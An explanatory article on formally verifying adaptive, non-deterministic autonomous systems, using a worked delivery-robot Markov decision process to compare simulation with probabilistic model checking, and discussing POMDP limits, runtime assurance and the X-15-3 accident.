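# Verifying adaptive, non-deterministic autonomous systems by simulation and by probabilistic model checking

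## What does it mean to prove that an autonomous system behaves correctly?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it works, with little or no human direction. Driverless cars are a familiar example, but engineers also use autonomy in space exploration, nuclear decommissioning and household robots. Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets a stated requirement. The strongest form of verification is a proof, a mathematical argument that covers everything the system could do, including behavior nobody thought to test. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of an international workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance of these systems as a still unresolved issue, which they attribute to putting sophisticated reasoning into a complex environment.

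Two methods provide evidence about systems that operate in uncertain environments. Simulation runs a computer model of the system many times and counts how often it fails. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of failure from a mathematical description of the system. What either method can show depends considerably on how the requirement is worded.

### "Never crashes" and "crashes at most 2% of the time"

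A system either meets the simplest requirements or does not. Safety, for example, is usually defined as something bad never happening, so a single bad outcome proves that the system is unsafe.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover, a program that builds and checks mathematical proofs, to show that a broad class of robot controllers avoids collisions. They first had to define what "never collides" means. When obstacles are stationary, it can be taken literally, since the robot is to blame for every collision. When obstacles move, no robot can guarantee this, because somebody can always drive into a robot that has stopped in a corner. They therefore proved passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot was standing still at the time. A robot could satisfy that by stopping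 in a spot where nobody can avoid it, so they also proved a stronger version in which the robot leaves others enough room to avoid the collision. The proof of passive safety assumes a known top speed for the obstacles. The proof of the stronger version also assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for them.

This approach handles uncertainty by assuming a limit on it. For example, the proof might assume that the position sensor is wrong by at most a set number of centimetres and cover every error up to that size. This works if a firm limit exists and is tight enough for the robot to still act, but much uncertainty has no such limit. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that robots work among people and unknown obstacles, with unreliable sensors and motors. A camera that usually detects pedestrians will occasionally miss one,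 and a limit on the size of the error can't express how often that happens.

If a robot can crash at all, the claim that it never crashes is false, whether it crashes once in ten million trips or every other day. Distinguishing these two cases requires a quantitative property, which is a requirement that includes a number, such as "the probability of a crash is at most 2%". This is weaker than "never crashes", but in uncertain surroundings it is usually the strongest claim that could be true.

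### A delivery robot

Take an invented robot that carries parcels across a site, much simpler than any real one. From its starting point it can go through a corridor or across a yard. Each attempt ends in one of three ways, with these probabilities:

| Route | Reaches the goal | Ends up back at the start | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Yard | 0.60 | 0.395 | 0.005 |

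The corridor is quick and a little dangerous. The yard is safer on any one attempt, but the robot often has to turn back. The delivery ends when the robot reaches the goal or crashes. The requirement is a crash probability of at most 2%.

The table gives probabilities for one attempt, but that requirement covers the whole delivery, during which the robot may end up back at the start and have to try again, perhaps by the other route. The corridor's 0.02 therefore doesn't show that the requirement is met, even though it equals the limit.

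The robot in this example is always in one of three states: start, goal or crash. A run is one execution from the starting state to an end, for instance start, start, goal. Suppose first that the robot always takes the corridor. The model is then a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Because the probabilities are fixed, the tenth attempt at the corridor has the same 0.02 chance of a crash as the first, however low the battery is by then, unless the modeller adds the battery level to the state.

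If the choice of route is left open, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an action is chosen from those available in the current state, and the next state is then drawn at random according to that action's probabilities. An MDP consists of a finite set of states S with an initial state, a finite set of actions A, and a function δ that gives, for a state s and an available action a, a probability distribution δ(s, a) over the next states. In the example, δ(start, yard) assigns probability 0.60 to the goal, 0.395 to the start and 0.005 to the crash. Modellers also label states, for example as "crash", so that requirements can refer to them.

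A policy is a rule that chooses the action in each state, such as "always take the corridor". It may also use its memory of the run so far ("corridor first, yard after any return") or choose at random. The literature also calls a policy a strategy, scheduler or adversary. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a standard tutorial, that a run has a well-defined probability only once a policy has settled every choice. The probability that the delivery robot crashes therefore depends on which policy it follows.

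### Chance, non-determinism and adaptation

People often use "non-deterministic" for anything that is hard to predict, which causes problems in this subject. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), an influential American research agenda, describes non-deterministic systems as ones that may respond differently to identical inputs because of random influences inside or around them. It describes adaptive systems as ones that modify their behaviour in response to their environment and learn from experience. It often combines the two terms into a single adjective, "adaptive/nondeterministic".

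People in aviation understandably group adaptive and non-deterministic systems together, because a test that expects the same output from the same input is unreliable for both. But a proof has to treat the two properties differently, and most of what the agenda calls non-deterministic is chance, which is different from both.

Chance means that several outcomes are possible and their probabilities are known. Examples are the 0.02 in the table and sensor noise, once someone has measured the noise's distribution.

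Verification researchers call a system non-deterministic when several next steps are possible and no probability is assigned to the choice between them. The table doesn't specify how often the robot takes the yard, and writing down "half the time" would add a claim about the robot that could be false. Forejt and colleagues list several reasons to leave such choices open in a model: the system may deal with other parties whose behaviour is unknown, several components may run side by side in an unpredictable order, or some part may be too complicated to describe, so the modeller allows anything it could do. The open choice can also belong to the system's own controller, as it does for the delivery robot.

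What we want to know about a choice depends on who makes it. The robot's designers can look for the best policy for choices they control, but a cautious engineer assumes the worst about choices that others make, such as whether a forklift driver gives way.

A system adapts when it uses what it observes or learns to change how it chooses its actions. Suppose a delivery robot starts with the rule "take the yard when it rains". It adapts if it counts how often it has to turn back from the yard and then rewrites the rule. Only following the rule is not adaptation, even though the robot is reacting to the weather. This is narrower than the aviation definition, which would arguably include responding to a pilot's command.

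A robot can have noisy sensors and an open choice of route without learning or adapting. Adaptation also fits the standard models less well than noise or open choices do. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) surveys MDPs and several richer related models, and lists as a limitation that none of them allows for agents that can learn and adapt.

### Writing the requirement down

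Before an algorithm can check a requirement such as "the robot should be reasonably safe", someone must restate it as a formula with exactly one meaning. A common language for such formulas is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which researchers first proposed for Markov chains and then extended to Markov decision processes (MDPs).

A basic PCTL property has the form P, then a comparison with a number, then a description of runs in square brackets. Inside the brackets, F means "eventually" and G means "always". A bound such as F≤3 means "within three steps", where a step of the delivery robot is one attempt at a route. Here are three requirements one might set for it:

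| In words | In PCTL |
|---|---|
| Whichever routes the robot chooses, the probability that it ever crashes is at most 2%. | P≤0.02 [ F crash ] |
| Whichever routes it chooses, it reaches the goal within three attempts with probability at least 0.9. | P≥0.9 [ F≤3 goal ] |
| Whichever routes it chooses, the delivery comes to an end, good or bad, with probability 1. | P≥1 [ F (goal ∨ crash) ] |

The symbol ∨ means "or". The first formula is the robot's actual requirement. It is equivalent to P≥0.98 [ G ¬crash ], where ¬ means "not". Both formulas mean that the probability of always staying out of the crash state is at least 98%.

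The third is not trivial, because in one conceivable run the robot returns to the start every time, forever. That run has probability zero, since each further return multiplies the probability by a number well below 1. So the delivery ends with probability 1, even though the yes-or-no claim that it ends in every conceivable run is false.

PCTL also has an "until" operator, which can express the order of events. For example, Forejt and colleagues give the formula P<0.4 [ ¬fail_A U fail_B ], which means that the probability of component B failing before component A is less than 0.4.

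Every row of the table includes the words "whichever routes the robot chooses", though none of the formulas do, because an MDP satisfies a PCTL property by definition only if the property holds under every policy, including those no engineer would install. That requirement is right when the designers don't control the choices. When they pick the robot's policy themselves, it may be far too strict, and they would rather ask whether some policy meets the bound, or fix the policy they intend to use and check the resulting Markov chain. A claim that a robot "satisfies" a 2% bound is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the bound holds under every policy, some policy, or the chosen one.

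An extension of PCTL includes queries that return the probability itself. Pmax=? [ F crash ] returns the highest crash probability under any policy, and Pmin=? [ F crash ] returns the lowest. If the maximum is at most 0.02, all policies meet the requirement. If only the minimum is at most 0.02, some policies meet it and others do not.

### Two ways to get an answer

Simulation is the more intuitive method. Someone writes a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings. At each step, the program draws random events, such as the wheels slipping or a person walking out, from a probability distribution called the disturbance model. After many runs, the share that ended in a crash is an estimate of the crash probability, with a margin of error that depends on the number of runs. When the method includes a stated chance of error and a formal property to check, it is called statistical model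 checking. The simulator can run the robot's real software even if nobody understands how that software works internally. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers this way of estimating the probability of failure, among other tasks. Simulation can also be fast, and the National Research Council expected that computers might test some aviation systems in millions of scenarios in a short time. The main weakness is that a simulator has to do something at every step, so whoever writes it must settle each non-deterministic choice, even without grounds for doing so.

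Probabilistic model checking works from the MDP or Markov chain directly. An algorithm covers every state of the model and computes the probability in question, so the answer can't miss a rare crash because it never came up in a sample. It can also leave choices open and report the worst case over all policies. The earliest work, in the 1980s, dealt with algorithms that toss coins, which people had found very hard to prove correct by hand. The method has since been used on working machines. In their 2025 overview, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeatedly applied it as the map of the building changed. The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole system down as states, and the number of states multiplies with each added detail, a problem called state explosion. If the delivery robot has ten battery levels and a door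 that may be open or shut, every location becomes twenty states.

### The model and the robot

Both methods examine a model rather than the physical robot in its surroundings. Model checking analyses an MDP that somebody wrote. Simulation may run the real control software, but the floor, the weather and the pedestrians are still simulated. Mitsch and colleagues make the same point about their own proofs, which rule out collisions "as long as the robot fits to the model". They write that formal verification can show that a model has no faults of a given kind, but not that the model is realistic. *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, likewise describes this sort of verification as "only as good as the model of the system".

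Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, turn this into a small piece of logic. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which holds of a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds of a real system in its real environment. Assumptions are what connects them:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model m, together with the data x behind it, satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and if the assumptions A hold for the whole combination u of model, data, system and environment, then the real system w in its environment e satisfies the operational guarantee G. For the delivery robot, m is the MDP and x might be a log of past trips used to estimate the 0.02. One of the assumptions in A is that the corridor this winter is as dangerous as it was when the log was kept. If the caretaker has since waxed the floor, the calculation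 is still correct, but it can no longer be used to predict how often this robot will crash.

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery and extracted 423 assumptions behind the guarantees. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned how the model simplifies the system or how faithful it is. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Sensors probably matter more to a robot's safety than that share suggests. Li and colleagues think that in many papers, researchers assume accurate sensing without saying so.

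A physical test can expose such a gap. In one case that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm meant to grasp pieces of space debris, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of real hardware.

Getting an accurate model can be the hardest part. Formal verification has typically assumed that one is available, according to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of methods that work from data when one is not. A system that rewrites its own rules is harder still to model, because it can make an accurate model inaccurate after the proof just by working as designed.

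## Why does adaptation make the proof hard?

Adaptation makes the proof hard partly because it makes the model larger, since the model has to record what the system has learned as well as where it is. Other difficulties would remain even on an infinitely fast computer, because the system may change after the proof, its surroundings may react to it, and it may be unable to observe some of what it needs to learn.

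### What the system has learned is part of its state

Two copies of the delivery robot stand at the start. One is new and follows the rule "take the yard". The other has turned back from the yard so often that it has changed its rule to "take the corridor". On the next attempt, the new robot crashes with probability 0.005 and the experienced one with probability 0.02. Each state of a Markov chain has fixed probabilities, so the modeller has to split "start" into two states, one for each rule.

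Splitting states works for any finite memory, but the number of states grows quickly. If the robot learns ten yes-or-no settings, such as whether to avoid each of ten doors, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A location that already needed twenty states for the battery and one door now needs 20,480. If the robot instead keeps a tally of its attempts at the yard and its returns from it, up to 100 attempts, the tally has 5,151 possible values. Schmerl, Andersson and colleagues, in *Challenges in Composing and Decomposing Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, attribute the state explosion in self-adaptive software to the number of configurations multiplied by the number of environments it meets. The modeller can avoid splitting states by leaving the learned choices open and computing the worst case over all of them, but that includes behaviour the robot would never learn.

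### A proof can go out of date

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) lists fifteen sources of uncertainty in self-adaptive software. One is model drift, in which the system changes its own structure and so no longer matches its model. The paper's example is a health-support system for patients at home. A wearable device measures the patient's vital signs and sends them to a medical analysis service. Depending on the result, the system may change the medication or call an alarm service, which sends an ambulance. Several companies offer each service, with different prices and failure rates.

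In an invented example, an analysis followed by an alarm may fail at most 3% of the time. Before deployment, an engineer picks the cheapest pair of services whose promised failure rates add up to 3% or less. Adding the rates is cautious because the chance that at least one of the two services fails is never more than the sum. If the alarm service's failure rate later rises from 2% to 4%, the engineer's choice may no longer meet the limit. The adaptive version of the system therefore records every success and failure, estimates the current rates, and switches to the cheapest pair that meets the limit now. After a switch, the engineer's calculation describes services that the patient's system no longer uses, and the new provider may not have existed when the engineer made it.

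Checking every known pair in advance would help with this, but the check needs failure rates, and switching can change them. If thousands of patients' systems find the same cheap alarm service reliable, they may all move to it. Weyns and colleagues note that a heavier load can reduce a service's availability, so the move could raise the failure rate that justified it. This effect wouldn't appear in the old records, because the service had never carried that load. Likewise, a delivery robot that learns to prefer the yard may wear the grass down to mud and turn back more often than its own data predict. Weyns and colleagues ask researchers who rely on past data to assess and quantify how well it predicts the future, which seems hardest to do for behaviour the system hasn't tried yet.

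The requirement can change too. In one scenario, a service that informs relatives becomes available, and the system must now call it after every alarm. No earlier proof about the alarm's failure rate covers this. Some changes take little work. If the site manager lowers the delivery robot's crash limit from 2% to 1%, an engineer who has already computed the crash probability only has to compare it with the new limit. But if the manager bans noise at night, and the model contains neither noise nor time of day, the engineer has to extend the model and start again.

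### Learning about something hidden

So far the robot has been able to observe its whole state. Usually part of the state is hidden, and learning is often an attempt to infer that part.

Suppose the yard is either dry or waterlogged for the whole delivery, with equal probability, and the robot can't tell which. It turns back 20% of the time when the yard is dry and 59% of the time when it is waterlogged. The average is 39.5%, as in the original table. But after the robot turns back once, the probability that the yard is waterlogged is 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.20), or about 75%, which raises the chance of turning back again to about 49%. After it turns back twice in a row, the probability that the yard is waterlogged is about 90%.

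This kind of model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds observations to an MDP, and the policy may use only the past actions and observations. The robot's belief is the probability it should assign to each possible state, given that history. Treating beliefs as states turns a POMDP back into an MDP, but usually one with infinitely many states, since each observation can produce a new belief.

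Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that this obstacle has no general solution. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) restates their result that no algorithm can compute, for every POMDP, the highest probability of eventually reaching a given set of states, or even approximate it to within a third. Even the question of whether the probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3 is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every model and always finish. For an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can compute the same quantity efficiently.

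The proof is hard, roughly, because the best policy may need to remember the full history, as *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) explains. In its nine-state example, the best policy without memory reaches the marked state with probability 37/64, about 0.58. A policy that acts differently on its first step gets about 0.64, and some policy achieves 0.65, though none achieves 0.70. A program can keep trying policies with longer memories and report each improvement, but in general it can't determine when to stop. If the marked state is a crash, the program may find a policy that breaks the 2% limit, but when no such policy exists, it may search forever without proving so.

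This is a limit on algorithms that must handle every model, and it leaves a lot open:

- If the engineer fixes a controller with finite memory, the model becomes a Markov chain again, and its crash probability is computable.
- If the task has a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable, though it can be very expensive.
- Algorithms can approximate the highest probability of staying safe forever in any POMDP, according to Fijalkow and colleagues. So designers can estimate how low their own controller could push the crash probability, even though the highest probability of reaching the goal may be out of reach.
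- Some classes of POMDP are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues approximate the probability of reaching a goal, as closely as desired, in models where the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The yard example can be written this way, because the yard stays dry or waterlogged throughout. It would no longer fit if the yard could flood unnoticed halfway through. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give exact algorithms for certain questions about success with probability 1, in models where the robot is almost certain to learn its full state eventually.

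Model checkers can also compute bounds. Bork and colleagues' method, built for a tool called Storm, replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite one. Where it stops exploring, it uses a worst-case assumption, for instance that every path it cut off ends in a crash. The resulting crash probability may be too high but never too low. A result of 1.5% would therefore show that the 2% requirement holds, but a result of 5% would leave the question open, and more computing is not generally guaranteed to bring the bound closer to the true probability. Another shortcut in safety analysis is to discount distant events, which makes the probability easier to approximate, but Bork and colleagues object that this underestimates the probability of late crashes.

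### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. In two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains, which determine how strongly the controls respond to an error. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that set the gains itself. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes how it worked. The controller monitored its own output for oscillations of about half a cycle per second, an early sign of instability. It lowered the gain when these exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain as high as stability seemed to permit. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft.

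On November 15, 1967, the X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace flight accident to that date in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. The timeline comes from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*:

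| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 drops from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet and begins to climb. |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far. The aircraft starts drifting slowly to the right. |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers. |
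| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drives the control surfaces back and forth at full speed. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

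Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate at or near maximum gain, and it raised the gain whenever it detected no trouble. They also identify causes outside the controller. Nobody had required environmental testing of the experiment that arced, one of the pilot's main instruments had two easily confused modes, and ground control kept reassuring Adams despite clear signs of malfunction. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it in time.

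Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in simulation, working from the radio transcript because they had no recorded flight data. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand combined pitch and roll surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and went into a limit cycle, as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They argue that the fault took the aircraft too far from the model used to design the controller for gain adjustments to compensate.

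They then designed a new adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability. In the same simulation, it recovered and finished the manoeuvre. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have been safe, "without a single exception". This goes well beyond the evidence, because the 80% loss of control effectiveness was an assumption and the new design includes a term for such a loss, so they tested it on a type of failure it was built to handle. A stability proof also doesn't address the problem of a confusing display. Still, the result is a good example of a proof that covers the adaptation itself, for the kinds of failure its designers included in the model.

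### How much can engineers establish before deployment?

Researchers on self-adaptive software mostly agree that a proof made before deployment isn't enough, but they disagree about how much it can contribute. According to Weyns and colleagues, engineers can use conventional methods in advance for the parts of the system that uncertainty barely affects. For the rest, engineers need evidence from the running system, which people and software keep adding to throughout its life. Weyns and colleagues call this perpetual assurances. The updated safety argument, they say, must be ready before the system starts doing anything that the previous argument didn't cover. They also point out that a model checker used for this during operation would itself need certification.

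Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, are more optimistic about what checking during operation can add. Many variables that are unknown at design time have known values once the system is running, which shrinks the state space. For example, the robot's ten learned settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but only one applies at any given moment, so a check of its current behaviour can ignore the others until a setting changes. The researchers also argue that some properties are easier to guarantee in operation, such as delay, which engineers can measure. They include safety among these properties, which is less convincing if the guarantee rests on measurement, because the first measurement to show a problem may come from a crash.

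Control theory offers another route, and *Software engineering for self-adaptive systems*, by de Lemos, Garlan and colleagues, lists it among the field's research challenges. The designers of the redesigned X-15 controller took this route, proving in advance that its adjustments stay stable under specified kinds of uncertainty. Whether such a proof is enough depends largely on whether anyone can list what might go wrong, which is more plausible for a control surface than for a market of online services.

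Other researchers try to connect the two stages. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) combines verification before and during operation with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) found that methods for the running system still generally made little use of design-time verification results.

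### From switching to open-ended learning

How hard the proof is depends heavily on what the system may change. The easiest case is switching among configurations that engineers already know. Schmerl and colleagues give the example of a news website that must answer every request within two seconds. One version handles up to 5,000 requests per second, and another handles 5,000 to 10,000. Engineers can verify each version separately, as they would any non-adaptive system. They must also verify the switch, which must happen within one second of a change in load, because the system could fail partway through it or keep switching back and forth when the load hovers around 5,000. With n configurations, engineers must verify n versions and up to n(n − 1) switches.

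Tuning a number within fixed limits, as the MH-96 did, is harder to verify because there are too many values to check one at a time. Engineers need an argument that covers the whole range, such as a stability proof or a formula for the failure probability with the tuned number left as a variable. Weyns and colleagues describe computing such a formula before deployment and filling in the current value during operation, which takes little computation. Even if every fixed value is safe, the system may be unsafe while the value is changing, because the adjustments themselves can cause oscillations.

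Open-ended learning is the hardest case. The system may acquire behaviour outside any list or range its designers wrote down, so there is nothing specific to verify in advance. Engineers can still verify a limit on what the system may do, whatever it learns. Weyns and colleagues suggest using model checking at design time to establish a safe envelope of behaviour, then checking during operation that each change keeps the system inside it. For the delivery robot, the envelope might be a list of permitted routes and speeds. The robot could then learn any way of choosing among them, and the proof would have to cover only the list.

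## How does probabilistic model checking compute a guarantee?

If a robot may learn any policy for choosing among its permitted routes, a proof about the robot has to hold for every such policy. Probabilistic model checking can supply this proof by calculation. An engineer specifies the model and the property, a program computes the highest or lowest probability, across all policies, that the property holds, and the engineer then works out what that number means for the system.

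### Writing the model and the property

PRISM and Storm are two well-established programs for probabilistic model checking. Both accept models written in PRISM's language, in which the delivery robot takes only a few lines:

```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = start, 1 = goal, 2 = crash

  [corridor] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [yard]     s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=1) + 0.395:(s'=0) + 0.005:(s'=2);
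  [stop]     s>0 -> 1:true;
endmodule

label "crash" = s=2;
```

The variable s records the robot's state. Each line that begins with an action's name in square brackets gives the condition under which that action is available, then its possible outcomes and their probabilities, where s' is the value of s after the action. Both routes are available at the start, and no line gives a probability for choosing between them, so the choice is non-deterministic. Once a delivery has finished, the "stop" action leaves s unchanged.

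The program builds the MDP by starting from the initial state and following every available action until it finds no new states. Here it finds three states. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, use as their main example a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The rules take a page or two of code, and the resulting model has about 22,500 states. They suggest simulating and drawing a model before checking it, to catch mistakes. The program cannot detect a mistyped probability, such as 0.002 instead of 0.02, if the probabilities still add up to 1.

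The query for the worst case is Pmax=? [ F "crash" ].

### Computing the worst case

Let x(s) be the highest probability of eventually crashing from state s. Forejt and colleagues give the equations that these numbers satisfy:

- x(s) = 1 if s is a crash state.
- x(s) = 0 if no policy can reach a crash from s.
- Otherwise, x(s) = max over available actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

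The third line means that the worst action is the one with the highest average risk over the states it may lead to. In the delivery robot's model, only the start needs calculating. Writing x for its value gives

x = max(0.02 + 0.08x, 0.005 + 0.395x).

In the corridor, the robot crashes at once with probability 0.02, and with probability 0.08 it returns to the start, where it faces the risk x again. The second expression describes the yard in the same way.

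Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. It begins with x = 0, puts that into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next x:

| Step | Corridor | Yard | New x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.0129 | 0.0216 |
| 3 | 0.021728 | 0.013532 | 0.021728 |

After n steps, x is the highest probability of crashing within n attempts. The corridor gives the larger value at every step, so x approaches the solution of x = 0.02 + 0.08x, which is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.17%. To find the lowest crash probability, the program takes the minimum instead of the maximum at each step. The yard gives the smaller value every time, and the result is 0.005/0.605, or about 0.83%.

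Two other algorithms are common. Policy iteration starts with some policy, computes its crash probability, and switches to any action that would raise that probability. If it starts from "always take the yard", at 0.83%, one trip through the corridor would raise the risk to 2.07%, so it switches to "always take the corridor", at 2.17%. It then stops, because switching back would lower the risk. Linear programming treats the problem as constrained optimisation and finds the smallest x that is at least 0.02 + 0.08x and at least 0.005 + 0.395x. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, points out that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas policy iteration and value iteration can take exponential time in the worst case. Most tools in competitions use value iteration anyway. On the board game, Storm took 0.015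 seconds with value iteration and 0.24 seconds with policy iteration.

### Reading the result

The maximum of 2.17% is above the 2% limit, so the robot fails its requirement. Repeated attempts at the corridor add the extra 0.17%. The model checker can also return the policy that produces the maximum, here "always take the corridor", which gives the engineer a concrete failure to examine.

The minimum is 0.83%, so some policies meet the limit, and designers who control the choice could install "always take the yard". Taking the corridor first and the yard after any return gives 2.07%, which is still too high. The opposite order gives 1.36%. A robot that chooses at random on each attempt meets the limit if it takes the corridor no more than about 81% of the time.

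The safest policy, "always take the yard", needs more attempts per delivery, averaging 1.65 compared with 1.09 for the corridor. Engineers can find such trade-offs by fixing a policy and checking the resulting Markov chain against other properties. Volk and colleagues did this for the policy most likely to win the board game. They found that that policy picked all the cherries before the raven arrived 77% of the time, compared with 91% for a policy aimed only at the cherries.

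The robot's two other requirements hold. The lowest probability of reaching the goal within three attempts is 93%, above the required 90%. To show that every delivery ends with probability 1, the program only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, as Forejt and colleagues explain. Here, either route can end the delivery on any attempt.

### Covering what the robot hasn't learned yet

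The 2.17% bound applies to many more policies than the few above. Suppose that under any policy, the probability of a crash within n attempts is at most x. With one more attempt allowed, the robot must first take either the corridor or the yard. If it returns to the start, it has n attempts left, so its remaining risk is at most x. Its total risk is therefore at most the larger of 0.02 + 0.08x and 0.005 + 0.395x, which is the next number that value iteration computes. This argument makes no assumption about how the robot picks its route, so the bound holds even if the robot chooses at random, consults a log of every past delivery, or uses a rule it has just learned.

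More generally, Forejt and colleagues note that some policy without memory or randomness always achieves the maximum probability of reaching a given set of states, and another achieves the minimum. The algorithm can therefore ignore more complicated policies. In POMDPs, by contrast, remembering the past can help.

Leaving choices open in the model is useful for adaptive systems. If the robot's ten learned settings only affect which route it takes, the modeller can leave the route open and keep twenty states per location instead of 20,480. The bound then holds on the first day and after a year of learning, and nobody has to understand the learning algorithm.

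The guarantee stops holding if the robot acquires an action that isn't in the model, such as a shortcut through the loading bay, or if the probabilities change. A robot that learns to drive faster may still take "the corridor", but the 0.02 probability came from slower trips. If engineers can bound how much the probabilities change, they can use an interval MDP, which has ranges in place of exact probabilities.

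The computed maximum can also be wrong if the robot learns to use information that the model leaves out. Suppose the corridor's 0.02 is an average of 0.035 in busy hours and 0.005 in quiet ones. If the robot comes to prefer the corridor in busy hours, its crash probability can reach 0.035/0.92, or 3.8%, well above that maximum. This happens because the robot's choice now depends on the time of day, which also affects the danger, even though the robot has no new actions and the corridor is no more dangerous than before. The modeller would have to add the time of day to the state.

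The bound can also be correct but too loose to use, since it covers a robot that picks the most dangerous option every time. The engineer can tighten the bound by restricting the robot's choices. For example, if the control software forces the robot to try the yard first, the worst case falls to 0.005 + 0.395 × 0.0217, or 1.36%. The robot can then learn any rule for later attempts and still meet the 2% limit. This restriction adds one state to the model, to distinguish the first attempt from the rest.

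### Stopping too early

Value iteration gets closer to the answer without quite reaching it, so the program usually stops once a step changes every value by less than a small threshold. This works well for the delivery robot, because eventually each step cuts the remaining error to 8% of what it was. It can fail badly in a model where little happens at each step.

Suppose a robot is waiting at a crossing. Each second, it stays where it is with probability 0.9999. Otherwise it sets off, and is equally likely to crash or to reach the goal. It will set off eventually, so the true crash probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0, and the first step raises it to 0.00005. If the program stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.0001, it stops here and reports a crash probability of 0.005%, one ten-thousandth of the true value.

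A smaller threshold helps in this case but doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of one in a million, the program runs for about 39,000 steps and reports 0.49. The error is 0.01, still ten thousand times the threshold. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that whatever threshold the user picks, the result can be arbitrarily wrong for some models. Value iteration also approaches the maximum from below, so it underestimates the maximum probability of a crash and makes the system look safer than it is.

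It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that in most case studies up to that time, value iteration converged fast enough for the result to be within the intended error. That is reassuring when exploring a design, but it isn't enough for a safety argument, where the reason for using model checking instead of sampling was to get a guarantee.

### Bounds from both sides

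Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by running the calculation twice, once from 0 upwards and once from 1 downwards. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close together. For the delivery robot's maximum:

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.02173 | 0.0694 |
| 4 | 0.02174 | 0.0324 |
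| 5 | 0.02174 | 0.0226 |

Answering a yes-or-no question may take only a few steps. By step 2 the lower bound is above 0.02, which proves that the 2% requirement fails. If the limit were 3%, the upper bound at step 5 would prove that the requirement holds.

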